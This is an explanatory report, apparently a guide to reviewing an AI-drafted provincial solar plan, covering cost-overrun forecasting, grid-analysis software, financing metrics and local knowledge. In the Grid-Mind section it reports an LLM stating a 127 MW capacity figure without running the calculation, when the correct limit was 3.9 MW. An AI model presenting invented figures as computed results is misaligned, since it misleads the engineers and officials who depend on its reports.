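2. Find the estimated and final cost of each, and divide the final cost by the estimate. A result of 1.2 means that the project cost 20% more than expected. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding projects with valid data as the hardest and most time-consuming part.
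3. Sort the results to see how often overruns of each size occurred.
4. Decide how much risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and add the corresponding percentage to the estimate.
5. Consider whether this project is riskier or safer than the group. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls for very clear and reliable evidence if the team's own estimate of the risk differs from the record.

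The same method works for time, using planned and actual durations.

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives an example based on rail projects. Investors willing to accept a 50% risk of an overrun should add 40% to a £4 billion estimate, for a budget of £5.6 billion. Those willing to accept only a 10% risk should budget £6.7 billion. Both figures come from the record of past projects, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

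*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) gives average overruns for 23 types of project, based on 11,011 projects. The following table shows some of them.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Projects more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
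| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the low solar figure to modularity. A solar farm repeats the same small unit thousands of times, while builders usually have to design a dam for one particular valley. Boston University researchers compiled data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries and also found that wind and solar plants had less construction risk and were less likely to be delayed.

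The province's $50 million project would cost $50.5 million with the average overrun for solar projects, and $54 million with the average overrun for transmission projects. Since the plan includes both a plant and a grid connection, the reviewer should look at the two separately and pay particular attention to the connection.

These figures are probably too low for an AI-generated plan. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the final investment decision, by which point a project has normally been through surveys and negotiations. They say overruns would be significantly higher if measured from an early feasibility study, and the solar plan is at an even earlier stage. They also exclude inflation and suspect that their sample favours well-managed organisations, which keep better records.

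The table also leaves out projects that nobody finished. A solar plant that never gets a grid connection has no final cost to compare with its estimate, so it can't raise the average. The 1% is useful evidence that solar plants seldom run far over budget once they have approval and funding, but weak evidence of how many planned plants get that far.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) acknowledges that past projects can't be used to predict events without precedent. But it also argues that the method has the greatest advantage when an organisation attempts something it has never done before, because the team has no experience of its own to draw on. This would apply to the province's first large solar plant.

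### Could AI forecast better than the project's own experts?

An AI system with good records can probably judge whether a project will meet its planned cost and schedule. Reference-class forecasting is based on the finding that a fairly simple statistic from past projects is often more accurate than the project team's estimate. An AI system could search more records, compare more features of each project and update its forecast every month. It also has no career that depends on the project being approved, although an LLM may still repeat the optimism of the documents it reads.

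Hong Kong's government has tested a system that compares a project's spending over time with the usual pattern and flags projects that depart from it. It was trained on records covering HKD 450 billion of spending and a combined 2,700 years of construction. Oxford Global Projects' *AI in action* (2022) found the system as accurate as the best human cost estimates.

The Association for Project Management's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the system's red flags for cost overruns were right 69% of the time, compared with 3% for random flags. A more advanced version forecast the cost of the whole portfolio to within 8%. One project had spent 1% of its budget after 29% of its planned time. The project team expected spending to catch up, but the system flagged the project for senior officials to investigate.

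The comparison with human estimates is stronger evidence than the comparison with random flags, which are easy to beat. Neither result applies directly to the solar plan, because the system needs spending data from a project that has already started. Hong Kong's projects also cost 15% less than forecast on average, which is unusual, and few provinces have such complete records.

NISTA, the UK government's infrastructure authority, describes a similar tool in its *Major Projects Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Its Early Warning System uses existing data to flag major projects at risk of a red rating, the lowest of three. At the end of March 2026, 34 of 189 projects were rated red and 109 amber. The officials responsible for the projects supply these ratings, unless NISTA has recently supported or reviewed a project and gives its own. NISTA is building the warnings into its reviews, while departments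 remain accountable for delivery. In *Hacking major projects* (2026), Grindlay, NISTA's lead data scientist, quotes a saying common among its staff: "Projects don't go wrong, they start wrong". If that is true, a warning based on data from a running project comes after the most important mistakes have been made.

LLMs can also forecast events for which no such dataset exists. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that LLMs may come close to the accuracy of a crowd of human forecasters on selected questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that LLMs will match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, around late 2026. The projection has a wide margin, from December 2025 to January 2028, and comes from a test with well-specified questions.

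For example, a planning office could ask an LLM how likely the grid company is to sign the connection agreement by 30 June, compare the answer with the project team's estimate, and record both to check against what happens. After a few dozen approvals, the office would know whose forecasts to trust.

### Engineering software with an LLM to explain it

Engineers already have software that calculates whether a grid can take a new power plant. In Grid-Mind, which Shamseldein presented in February 2026, an LLM reads a request in ordinary language and passes it to such software. It asks for clarification if the request doesn't include the connection point, the size or the type of plant. The software then runs up to four checks:

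1. It calculates power flows and voltages with the new plant connected. Voltages must stay within 5% of their normal level, and no equipment may carry more than its rated load.
2. It takes one piece of equipment out of service at a time and checks whether the new plant causes failures that would not have occurred before.
3. It can simulate a short circuit and check that the generators on the grid stay synchronised.
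4. It can compare the strength of the grid with the size of the plant. The grid's short-circuit power at the connection point should be at least three times the plant's capacity, or roughly 150 megavolt-amperes for a 50 MW plant.

The software alone produces the result ("approve", "reject" or "borderline") and the figures behind it. The LLM explains them and may add a comment, for example that the plant exceeds a limit only slightly.

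Shamseldein found during development that this separation was not enough. When asked how much load one point on a test grid could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a figure of about 127 MW without running the calculation. The correct limit was 3.9 MW. Grid-Mind now sends recognised capacity questions directly to the software. It also checks for answers that contain figures when the LLM has run no relevant calculation, and adds a warning to those it detects.

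In a test of 50 requests using the model DeepSeek-V3, Grid-Mind chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, 84% of the time. Most errors were unnecessary requests for clarification, which don't put false figures in a plan. The test of the safeguards doesn't show how much they help, because even without them the two models used the software for all eight capacity questions.

This design gives the reviewer a figure from a known calculation that an engineer can repeat, but it does not ensure that the software models the grid accurately. Shamseldein tested Grid-Mind on standard test networks and has not compared its results with the kind of full studies that grid companies use.

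Suppose the province's grid company replaced a burnt-out transformer with a smaller one last year, but nobody updated the network model. Grid-Mind might correctly calculate that the old transformer could take 50 MW. The system should send a case to a person when the calculation fails, information is missing or a figure can't be traced to a source. This error would meet none of those conditions, because the calculation would run normally. Someone has to compare the model with the equipment in the substation. The grid company also has to confirm that it hasn't promised the same capacity to another developer.

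Even with an accurate grid model, the software may run the wrong analysis. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, had LLMs write programs for grid software. They compared their full method, which gives the model selected documentation and targeted corrections, with a simpler way to repair faulty programs. Among answers that passed the numerical check under both methods, a review confirmed that the program ran the requested analysis in 88% of cases with the full method and 66% with the simpler one. A correct number therefore does not prove that the method was right, and an engineer should be able to read the program as well as the result.

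### What can planning agents check?

Besides explaining a calculation, AI planning agents can draft a plan, test it against a set of rules, correct the errors and repeat this many times. An agent could do this for hundreds of designs, while a human team could do it for a few.

*CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tools can help a model meet a plan's constraints. It presents 5,670 tasks, based on maps of Chinese cities, that involve assigning land uses, adding roads and placing charging stations. When a DeepSeek model could only write text, 17% to 28% of its plans met all the constraints, depending on the type of task. When it could also read the data files, run a program that checked its plan and make corrections, 96% to 100% did. A much smaller model reached 100% on all three types after training for these tasks.

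*Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (Yang, Li and Biljecki, 2025) argues that AI agents could guarantee that a plan has no zoning violations. Planners would rate and comment on the proposals, then accept them or ask for revisions. This is a position paper and does not test the guarantee, but the argument is strong for rules that programmers can express exactly. Software can apply every rule to every plot of land and repeat the check after each change. A person checking by hand will be slower and will probably miss more violations.

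The feasibility guarantee covers only the rules and data in the system. Zhang and colleagues call a plan feasible if it meets constraints such as a budget, a number of sites and one use per plot. Their data come from OpenStreetMap, a public map, and include no land-ownership records. An agent could therefore propose a road that meets the constraints but crosses land whose owner refuses to sell.

For the solar plant, the work might divide as follows.

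| Part of the review | Software can check | Someone has to inspect or ask | Another body has to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and ground | Slope, flood maps, sunshine data | Soil, drainage, access for lorries | A contractor accepts the ground risk |
| Grid connection | Power flows, voltages, capacity in the network model | Actual equipment in the substation | The grid company signs a connection agreement |
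| Permits | Missing documents, exact zoning rules, past waiting times | Wildlife and other environmental surveys | Each authority grants its permit |
| Land rights | Entries in the land register | Boundaries and current use | Owners sign leases |
| Procurement | Deadlines and completeness of bids | The bidder's previous work | A supplier signs at a fixed price |
| Labour and equipment | Past prices and delivery times | The contractor's crews and machines | Suppliers reserve equipment and delivery dates |
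| Responsible body | Past projects and vacant posts | Whether staff can manage the contract | The government funds the necessary posts |

More of the inspection work will probably become automatic. Drones can already survey a field, and sensors can measure the condition of a transformer. But even an excellent forecast that the grid company will sign an agreement does not commit it to connecting the plant, and a correct calculation does not replace the signature of the engineer who is legally responsible for the design.

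A forecast can still help the province decide what to do while it waits. If there is a 95% chance that the grid company will sign, it may be worth paying for the detailed design now, but it would be unwise to order the panels. The plan should state for each item whether someone has calculated it, inspected it, agreed to it or only assumed it. In the solar plan, the grid connection is currently an assumption.

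## Can the project be financed on the plan's terms?

Even if the grid company signs a connection agreement, somebody still has to find $50 million. Plans often deal with this in one sentence, such as "the project is financially viable", which merges three separate claims:

- The project is worth more to society than it costs.
- It will earn enough to repay its lenders.
- This government or company can raise the money now.

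Whether a project benefits the public, whether it can repay its lenders, and whether the government can borrow for it are separate questions. A rural road may save thousands of people an hour a day and never earn anything for a bank. A casino may easily repay its lenders and badly harm local families. A province that has reached its legal debt limit can't borrow to build even an excellent power plant.

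### Is the plant worth its cost?

Net present value (NPV) is the value today of a project's future income minus its costs. Money that arrives later is worth less, because money available today could earn a return elsewhere, and the discount rate sets how much less. At 5%, a dollar that arrives in 25 years is worth about 30 cents today, and at 10% about 9 cents.

For a project that costs I now and brings in C₁, C₂ and so on over T years, at a discount rate r:

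NPV = −I + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + C_T/(1 + r)^T

If the yearly sum C is always the same, this shortens to:

NPV = C × [1 − (1 + r)^−T]/r − I

The solar plan has I = $50 million, C = $4.456 million and T = 25. At 5%, the fraction equals 14.094, so the income is worth $62.8 million today and the NPV is +$12.8 million. At 10%, the fraction equals 9.077, the income is worth $40.4 million and the NPV is −$9.6 million. The NPV reaches zero at a discount rate of about 7.4%.

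This calculation covers only the money that the plant earns and spends. To judge the plant's worth to society, an economist would also count effects outside its accounts, such as fewer power cuts at the hospital or the loss of grazing land. If the net benefit of these effects were $1.5 million a year, the NPV at 10% would rise from −$9.6 million to +$4.1 million. Lenders need a separate calculation because these effects don't change how much cash the plant has available to repay its loans.

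### Can it repay its lenders?

The debt service coverage ratio (DSCR) compares the cash available for debt payments in a year with the payments due:

DSCR = cash available for debt payments / (interest + repayment of the loan)

Suppose the province borrows $35 million over 15 years in equal yearly payments and puts in the other $15 million itself. At 5% interest, it owes $3.37 million a year and the DSCR is 4.456/3.37 = 1.32. At 10%, it owes $4.60 million and the DSCR is 0.97. So the same plant is financially sound in a country where the interest rate is 5%, but cannot cover its debt payments where the rate is 10%.

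Lenders want a ratio comfortably above 1 because otherwise one cloudy year could cause a missed payment. If a bank required 1.30, the plan would just pass at 5%. At 10%, the bank would lend no more than $26.1 million, and the province would have to provide $23.9 million instead of $15 million.

A 20-year loan at 10% lowers the yearly payment and raises the DSCR to 1.08, but it doesn't make the plant a better investment. The NPV at 10% is still −$9.6 million, because it doesn't depend on the repayment schedule. A reviewer who sees only the improved DSCR might think the longer loan had fixed the project.

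### What money costs in different countries

The cost of capital is the return that lenders and investors together require from a project. If 70% of the money is debt at 10% and 30% comes from investors who want 13%, the cost of capital is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 13% = 10.9%.

The table shows rates for solar projects with an investment decision in 2024. They come from the *Cost of Capital Observatory* (2025) of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that asks developers and financiers about real projects. The table's last column applies these rates to the solar plan, assuming that there is no tax and that the price and operating costs stay the same in money terms for 25 years.

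| Country | Cost of capital | NPV of the solar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia* | 6.0–7.0% | +$7.0 million to +$1.9 million |
| Thailand* | 6.0–8.0% | +$7.0 million to −$2.4 million |
| Philippines* | 7.0–8.5% | +$1.9 million to −$4.4 million |
| Viet Nam | 8.5–10.0% | −$4.4 million to −$9.6 million |
| Indonesia | 8.5–11.0% | −$4.4 million to −$12.5 million |
| Mexico | 9.5–11.5% | −$7.9 million to −$13.8 million |
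| India | 10.0–11.5% | −$9.6 million to −$13.8 million |
| South Africa | 11.0–13.5% | −$12.5 million to −$18.4 million |
| Brazil | 11.5–12.5% | −$13.8 million to −$16.2 million |

*Few responses, so the rates are only indicative.

This plan, with these figures, would need different terms in India or Brazil. Solar power can still be a good investment in both countries, where developers build a great deal of it at other costs and prices. The IEA's *Cost of capital expectations for 2025 diverge amid rising uncertainty* (2025) puts the cost of capital for renewable projects in emerging and developing economies at at least double that in advanced economies.

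The solar plan shows why the cost of capital matters so much for a plant that buys no fuel. To break even, the plant must sell electricity at about $50 per MWh if capital costs 5%, and about $72 if capital costs 10%. Financing makes up 36% of the first price and 56% of the second. These shares are close to those in the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), where the cost of capital accounts for about a third of the break-even price of solar power in advanced economies and China, and at least half in other emerging and developing economies.

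Financing costs also depend more on the country than on the technology. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) attribute 56% of the variation in these costs to country conditions such as interest rates and government credit, 24% to the technology, and the rest to the two in combination. Their modelled financing costs range from about 3% in the United States and Australia to above 10% in the riskiest economies. These figures are estimates, not rates that banks charged.

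A reviewer can't directly compare these rates with the IEA's, because Dardour and colleagues give real rates, which exclude inflation, while the IEA's include it. An AI-generated plan could easily take a rate from one source and a price forecast from another. With 5% inflation, a 10% rate that includes inflation is a real rate of only about 4.8%. If the buyer agrees to raise the price with inflation every year, and operating costs rise equally fast, the solar plan's NPV at that 10% is +$14.3 million instead of −$9.6 million. So before arguing about the rate, the reviewer should find out whether the sales contract adjusts the price for inflation. The IEA's rates are also for local currencies, whereas the plan is in dollars.

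The IEA's figures are also for projects with long-term contracts that fix most of their income in advance. Dardour and colleagues cite an estimate that capital costs roughly twice as much for projects that sell at market prices. If nobody has signed a contract for $60 per MWh, the rates in the table are too low for the solar plan.

They may also be out of date. The IEA reports that long-term borrowing costs rose in 2026 after war broke out in the Middle East, and warns that the cost of capital in poorer countries may rise further. An increase from 7% to 8% would turn the solar plan's NPV from +$1.9 million to −$2.4 million.

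### Terms that somebody has to confirm

Financiers told the IEA they worry about public electricity buyers that don't pay on schedule. Suppose the province's utility pays for the last three months of the year after the year ends. The plant would receive $1.3 million less that year, and its DSCR would drop from 1.32 to 0.93 even with a 5% loan. The reviewer should therefore ask for the utility's accounts and its record of paying other power plants.

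A fall in the local currency can do similar damage, because foreign lenders often lend in dollars while customers pay for electricity in local currency. If the currency loses a quarter of its value against the dollar, the plant's yearly cash falls from $4.456 million to $3.342 million, and the DSCR at 5% falls to 0.99. Companies can buy protection against this, but the IEA says it is often expensive and limited in availability and duration. Nearly three-quarters of the finance in the IEA's survey was in local currency, which avoids the problem but usually carries a higher interest rate. The solar plan gives its price in dollars, so the first thing to check is whether the buyer will actually pay in dollars.

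Governments can change the terms after a project is built. REglobal, a trade publication, reports that retroactive changes to subsidies in Viet Nam could affect more than $13 billion of solar and wind investment. A lawyer has to find out whether the sales contract would entitle the owner to compensation for such a change, and which court would hear a claim.

A guarantee from the national treasury may reassure lenders, but the treasury has to agree to it, and the guaranteed loan may count towards the legal limit on public debt. Whether the treasury can give the guarantee depends on the wording of the debt law and on how much the government has already borrowed or guaranteed. Some of those figures may be in a ministry spreadsheet that no AI system has seen.

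If a donor has promised a $10 million grant but pays it two years after the builder needs the money, a bridging loan at 10% would cost the province $2.1 million in interest. The risk that grants will be delayed or cancelled has probably grown, since the IEA notes a sharp decline in official development aid in 2025.

Outside money can make a large difference where it does arrive. The 600 MW Monsoon Wind project in Laos received $692 million in financing, including cheap loans from development banks and export credit agencies, according to REglobal. *Cheaper renewable power does not solve the capital problem for poorer countries* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a University of Paderborn model of a low-income country that imports fossil fuels. In the model, stable international finance for renewable power can speed up growth, but funding it from scarce domestic investment can cause a damaging short-term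 squeeze. The province should therefore ask where its own $15 million would come from. If the money would otherwise repair roads, the plan should include the cost of leaving them unrepaired.

### What an LLM could check in loan applications

Banks already have written rules for much of this. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested whether an LLM could apply them at Erste Bank in Austria. The model, Claude Opus 4.8, first read the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending policy and turned those that set requirements for an application's content into rules. Voboril repeated this five times and kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs. The model then checked 11 real applications against every rule, 396 checks in all.

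| Result | Checks | Meaning or example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 | The application met the rule, or the rule did not apply |
| Policy exception | 41 | A departure that the bank may allow but must document, such as missing collateral |
| Non-compliant | 38 | An empty section on environmental and social risk |
| Missing information | 25 | Mostly references to documents that the model could not open |
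| Manual review | 2 | Whether the owners had to pay in their share first; unclear requirements for capital and cash flow |

The model flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions that the bank already knew about, and some that the bank's staff had missed. It identified a twelfth but passed the application because the text already mentioned the exception. It did not flag the thirteenth, an application that lacked covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to the lender, such as keeping its debt below a certain level. The document listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to.

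These are good results for a prototype, and a planning office could use something similar. The model also raised false alarms, but Voboril did not count them because checking every finding would have taken too much expert time. It is therefore unclear how much work the system would save.

Only two checks ended in "manual review", but this is a poor measure of how much judgement lending requires. The first step had already removed paragraphs about who may approve a loan and who must review it. The policy also refers to 38 other documents, including one on financing renewable energy, which Voboril left out of the test. That would be one of the first documents to read for the solar plant. "Compliant" describes only what the application says, so if it states that the owners have paid in $15 million, somebody still has to check the bank account.

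### When the AI builds the spreadsheet correctly

An AI agent can now build a whole financial model, with linked formulas and forecasts. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 24 agents three years of a company's accounts and asked for a full valuation. The researchers checked the mechanics, such as whether the balance sheet balanced, separately from judgements such as the discount rate. All 24 agents did better on the mechanics than on the judgements. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed 93% of the mechanical checks and 78% of the judgement checks, while senior analysts passed 92.5% and 88.9%.

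Claude Fable 5 scored 53.4 out of 100 overall, above the average finance student (43.2) and below all 12 senior analysts, who averaged 88.3. It took about 20 minutes per valuation, compared with 200 for the seniors. Newer models have come out since the test in July 2026, and valuing a company is different from financing a power plant. Still, the gap suggests that a reviewer of the solar plan would do better to ask why the discount rate is 7% than to recalculate the NPV.

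There is often no single correct discount rate to compare the AI's with. Lu and colleagues also compared professional analysts who had valued the same company independently. Their discount rates were within half a percentage point of each other in only 13% of comparisons, and the median difference was about 1.5 points. For the solar plan, raising the rate from 7% to 8.5% changes the NPV from +$1.9 million to −$4.4 million, so two competent analysts could disagree about whether to build the plant. A reviewer shouldn't reject the AI's rate merely because it differs from their own.

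The reviewer can ask which comparable projects the discount rate comes from, in what year and currency, and with what kind of contract. The agents seem to have been weak at justifying their rates. About 40% of their discount rates were round multiples of half a percentage point, against 12% in the professionals' spreadsheets, although the agents ranked companies by risk about as consistently as the professionals did. They also rarely tested how the result would change if the business performed differently. The solar plan needs such a test for at least the output, the price and late payment by the utility.

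AI will probably get better at choosing assumptions, but this would help less with securing the commitments behind them. Fornabaio, Saloum and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability Transitions*, expect AI to improve risk assessment and speed up the work of development banks, but warn that better data may not overcome the deeper economic constraints on investment. Suppose the solar plan lists a loan as "confirmed" based on a letter from a bank. An LLM can notice that the letter is conditional on approval by the bank's board and expires in March. A person then has to ask the bank what its board still wants to see, and perhaps offer it something.

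### Who bears the loss?

A financing agreement also decides who loses money if things go wrong. For the solar plant, the main choices might look like this.

| Event | Who could bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The plant produces less than expected | The owner, or the builder if it guaranteed the plant's performance |
| Construction costs more than planned | The owner, or the builder under a fixed-price contract |
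| The grid connection is late | The owner, or the grid company if it agreed to pay compensation |
| The utility pays late or not at all | The owner and then its lenders, or the treasury under a guarantee |
| The local currency falls | The owner if it has a dollar loan and local income, or the utility if it must pay in dollars |
| Interest rates rise | The owner if the rate is variable, or the lender if it is fixed |

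Whoever accepts a risk normally wants something in return. A builder who offers a fixed price will add a margin, and a utility that must pay in dollars may have to raise its customers' bills when the local currency falls. An AI system can compare hundreds of such arrangements and estimate what each would cost, but the parties still have to accept one of them. Some of the people who may end up paying, such as the utility's customers, take no part in the negotiations.

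Suppose a treasury guarantee cuts the interest rate from 10% to 7%. The yearly payment falls from $4.60 million to $3.84 million, and the DSCR rises from 0.97 to 1.16. A plan could present this as a cheaper project, although the plant is no less likely to fail. The province saves $0.76 million a year, but the country's taxpayers may have to repay up to $35 million plus interest. Someone with authority over the treasury has to decide whether that is a fair trade.

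## What do local people and officials know that the system does not?

Local knowledge is what people know about a place because they live, work or govern there. An AI system can draw only on its training, its instructions and the data it can reach, and much local knowledge is in none of these. This goes beyond the gap between US and Chinese questions in UPBench, because here there may be no text to learn from at all. The solar plan could lack at least four kinds of local knowledge:

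- Facts that nobody recorded. The land register lists the site as vacant, but about 40 families graze goats there every spring. They have no title to the land and have never applied for one.
- Records that are out of date. According to the road map, the bridge on the access road can carry 80 tonnes. After a flood last year, the district engineer lowered the limit to 15 tonnes and put up a sign. The lorry with the plant's main transformer is much heavier than that.
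- Practices that differ from the written rules. The law gives the permit office 60 days to decide on an environmental permit. In practice, the office starts counting only after its inspector has visited the site, and the inspector has no car.
- People's likely response to a proposal. Ten years ago a quarry company promised the village jobs and then brought in its own workers. Several landowners will probably turn away the next company that wants their land and promises jobs.

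Using this knowledge early often costs much less than discovering it late. If each of the 40 families accepted $500 a year for the lost pasture, the plant would pay $20,000 a year, less than half a percent of its $4.456 million. If the families instead blocked the road and delayed the opening by a month, the plant would lose about $438,000 in sales, equal to nearly 22 years of compensation.

### Knowledge scattered among many people

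People who discuss what planners can't know often raise four older arguments. None is about LLMs, and each supports a narrower conclusion than "a machine can't know this".

The economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that finding the best use of an economy's resources would be a matter of logic if one authority had all the relevant facts, but that these facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of many people. He accepted that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but thought they would lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle this week. Statistics can't convey such knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. He concluded that planners should leave the decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

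Hayek's point about statistics applies less strongly to an LLM than to a 1945 planning board. A statistician would have to reduce the site to "vacant land, 100 hectares", while an LLM can read a herder's letter and keep the detail about spring, but only if someone writes the letter. Hayek adds that people's special knowledge is useful only if they make the decisions that depend on it or actively cooperate in them. A herder who expects the province to take the land or tax the goats has good reason not to cooperate.

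Hayek says that local people also need information from elsewhere to make decisions, and that prices can supply it in condensed form. The villagers, for example, don't know how much spare capacity the grid has. The province could use prices by inviting landowners to offer sites at a rent they choose. An owner with a good hay field would ask for more, and the planning office wouldn't need to know why. But the herders could not make an offer, because they have no title to the land.

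### Skills that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) starts *Tacit Knowing* from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". People can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, and recognise a face without being able to say which features they go by. Witnesses could assemble a likeness from a British police file of 550 facial characteristics, but the police used the result only as one clue among others. Polanyi accepts that researchers can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but learners still have to discover how to combine them, which instructions can't fully explain.

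A foreman who has built roads in the district for 30 years may look at the site and know that lorries will sink there in April. If asked why, the foreman might mention the colour of the soil but be unable to give other reasons, so an interviewer would not learn how to make the same judgement.

This argument is about what people can put into words, not what a machine can learn. Software now learns to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. A model trained on thousands of pictures of fields, with records of where lorries got stuck, might judge the ground as well as the foreman does, but the province may have only a dozen such records.

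Polanyi's argument also covers only part of the missing knowledge. The herders could explain the grazing and the inspector could explain the delay in a sentence or two, but the planning office doesn't know these things because nobody asked them.

### Practical skill and failed state plans

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for skill that comes from practical experience. Some of this skill applies only in one place. In his example, a captain who can navigate any ocean hands over the ship near a major port to a pilot who knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of the pilot's knowledge would be useless in another harbour.

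Scott contrasts this skill with the simplified records that states use. A land-tax map shows each plot's borders and owner, but nothing inside the borders. Such records can also describe things that don't exist. When Russian reformers before the First World War tried to replace villagers' scattered strips of land with single farms, some farmers consolidated their land only on paper and kept farming the strips. Even with access to every register, an AI system would have described consolidated farms that didn't exist.

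Written procedures have the same weakness. In a work-to-rule strike, workers follow every rule exactly, and production can almost stop, because normal work depends on informal practices that no rulebook contains. If an LLM schedules the solar plant from the province's official procedures, its schedule will leave out the informal practices that officials rely on.

Scott argues that the worst disasters of state planning, such as Soviet collectivisation and forced resettlement in Tanzania, required four things together: simplified records, excessive confidence in scientific design, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. He objects only to planning that excludes local knowledge. An LLM makes simplified records quicker to produce. How much harm this does depends largely on whether people in the province can refuse the resulting plans.

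Scott's book is also a poor basis for predicting that machines will never replace practical skill. Scott writes that an early attempt to automate machine tools failed because the designers left no room for an experienced operator's adjustments, but computer-controlled machine tools are now standard in factories. Scott himself quotes older seamen in Indonesia who say that anyone can steer these days, with charts and compasses.

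### Problems with no agreed formulation

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) call planning problems "wicked" partly because nobody can formulate them definitively. They argue that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so a policy can't be correct or false in the way a calculation can.

In the province, the energy office may think the problem is too little electricity. The hospital director may think it is power cuts, which a battery in the basement might solve sooner than a solar plant would. The herders may think it is shrinking pasture, which the plant would make worse. A complete survey of the goats would help all of them understand the consequences, but it would not show which problem the province should solve first.

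This argument applies to human experts as much as to machines. It implies that more data won't reveal a single correct description of the problem, so somebody has to choose one. It doesn't show that an LLM would describe the problem worse than a consultant, and an LLM could probably list more possible descriptions in less time. Some questions about the plant still have factual answers, such as whether the bridge can carry the transformer.

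### Could an AI system find these things out?

There is a strong case that an AI system could learn what local people and officials know. Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, points out that the planners in Scott's own account work to make society easier to know, and often learn much of what they need. AI makes this cheaper. Satellite images can show where animals graze, and sensors can measure how a bridge bends under a lorry. An LLM could interview every household by phone in its own language and read every response to a public consultation. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, include ClimateIQ, a project that aims to give communities highly local data on climate threats. Choi (2026), in *Mapping and Comparing Climate Equity Policy Practices Using RAG LLM-Based Semantic Analysis*, found climate equity plans for 192 US cities and used an LLM to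 extract their policies, because no planner can read everything other cities publish.

Human experts may also know less about a place than the system does. A consultant who visits the site for two days in August will miss the goats that graze there in spring, while ten years of satellite images would include every spring. Scott describes agricultural advisers in Malaysia who had mostly grown up in towns and knew nothing of the villagers' method of using black ants to drive red ants off a mango tree. But it is easy to conclude too much from stories like this. *The Aestheticising Vice*, Seabright's critical review of Scott's book, tells of winegrowers who trusted textbook knowledge. Seabright writes that nobody who hears the beginning of the story expects it to end well, but the winegrowers ended up with a wine on the list of the Tour d'Argent restaurant.

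How much of this answers the problem depends on what is missing.

AI could discover a great deal about the grazing. Satellite images might reveal the trails and the cropped grass, but not who owns the goats, whether the families pay anyone for access, or whether they have another pasture. Interviews could fill these gaps if the families were willing to talk. Someone would then have to decide which version to record. In early nineteenth-century France, a deputy, Lalouette, proposed to collect all local farming practices and make them law. According to Scott, one obstacle was that the practices varied from farm to farm, so powerful locals could have had their preferred version written down while others lost rights they depended on.

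The bridge is the easiest case for AI, because a system could check the date of each record, search for recent photographs and send the district engineer one question. But the plan may rely on hundreds of records, and an outdated one usually looks like any other. Scott compares a land map to a still photograph of a river's current. A driver who uses the bridge every day would notice the wrong figure at once.

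For the permit, past applications might show that the office usually takes 140 days instead of 60. That would be enough to correct the schedule, but it would not reveal that the cause is a missing car, which the province could replace for far less than the delay costs. The inspector knows this but may not want to admit in writing that the office misses its legal deadline. Scott describes local officials who understated the area under cultivation and exaggerated crop losses to keep taxes down. Reading their reports more carefully would not have helped much. A colleague whom the inspector trusts may learn more over coffee than from a questionnaire, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

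The landowners' response is the hardest to collect because they haven't fully made up their minds. It depends on who asks, what they offer and whether the neighbours have signed. A model might correctly predict that most owners will refuse the current offer, which would be useful, but a conversation with them can also change the offer. Even an accurate prediction would not settle the separate question of residents' right to a say.

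Consultation responses may help with several of these problems, depending on how a system processes them. In *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy*, Larosa, Hoyas and colleagues (2025) prepared countries' climate pledges for analysis by language models. Their program removed sentences of fewer than 25 words that occurred more than five times. This is sensible for long official documents, where such sentences are often page headers. In a consultation, the same rule would delete "We graze our goats there in spring" if six families had written it.

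### What practitioners asked for

In *SpheriCity*, Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026) asked people who work on urban waste and recycling what they would need from an AI system. SpheriCity is a prototype chatbot that answers questions from 36 reports, about 2,800 pages in all, on how cities use and dispose of materials. In a one-hour online workshop, three experts looked at sample answers and discussed what would make them trust or distrust one. The workshop produced 15 statements for rating answers. Six experts then used all 15 to rate three answers to each of 13 questions, one from each of three methods of searching the reports, which gave 3,510 ratings.

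The experts wanted sources with page numbers so they could check claims quickly. They preferred a partial answer they could verify to a complete one they couldn't. They distrusted answers that kept promoting a policy without mentioning its drawbacks. They also wanted answers that suited the place in question, since a general statement about cities can be true and still mislead. One expert asked for a way to add notes on problems in the answers, and another suggested including recommended reading.

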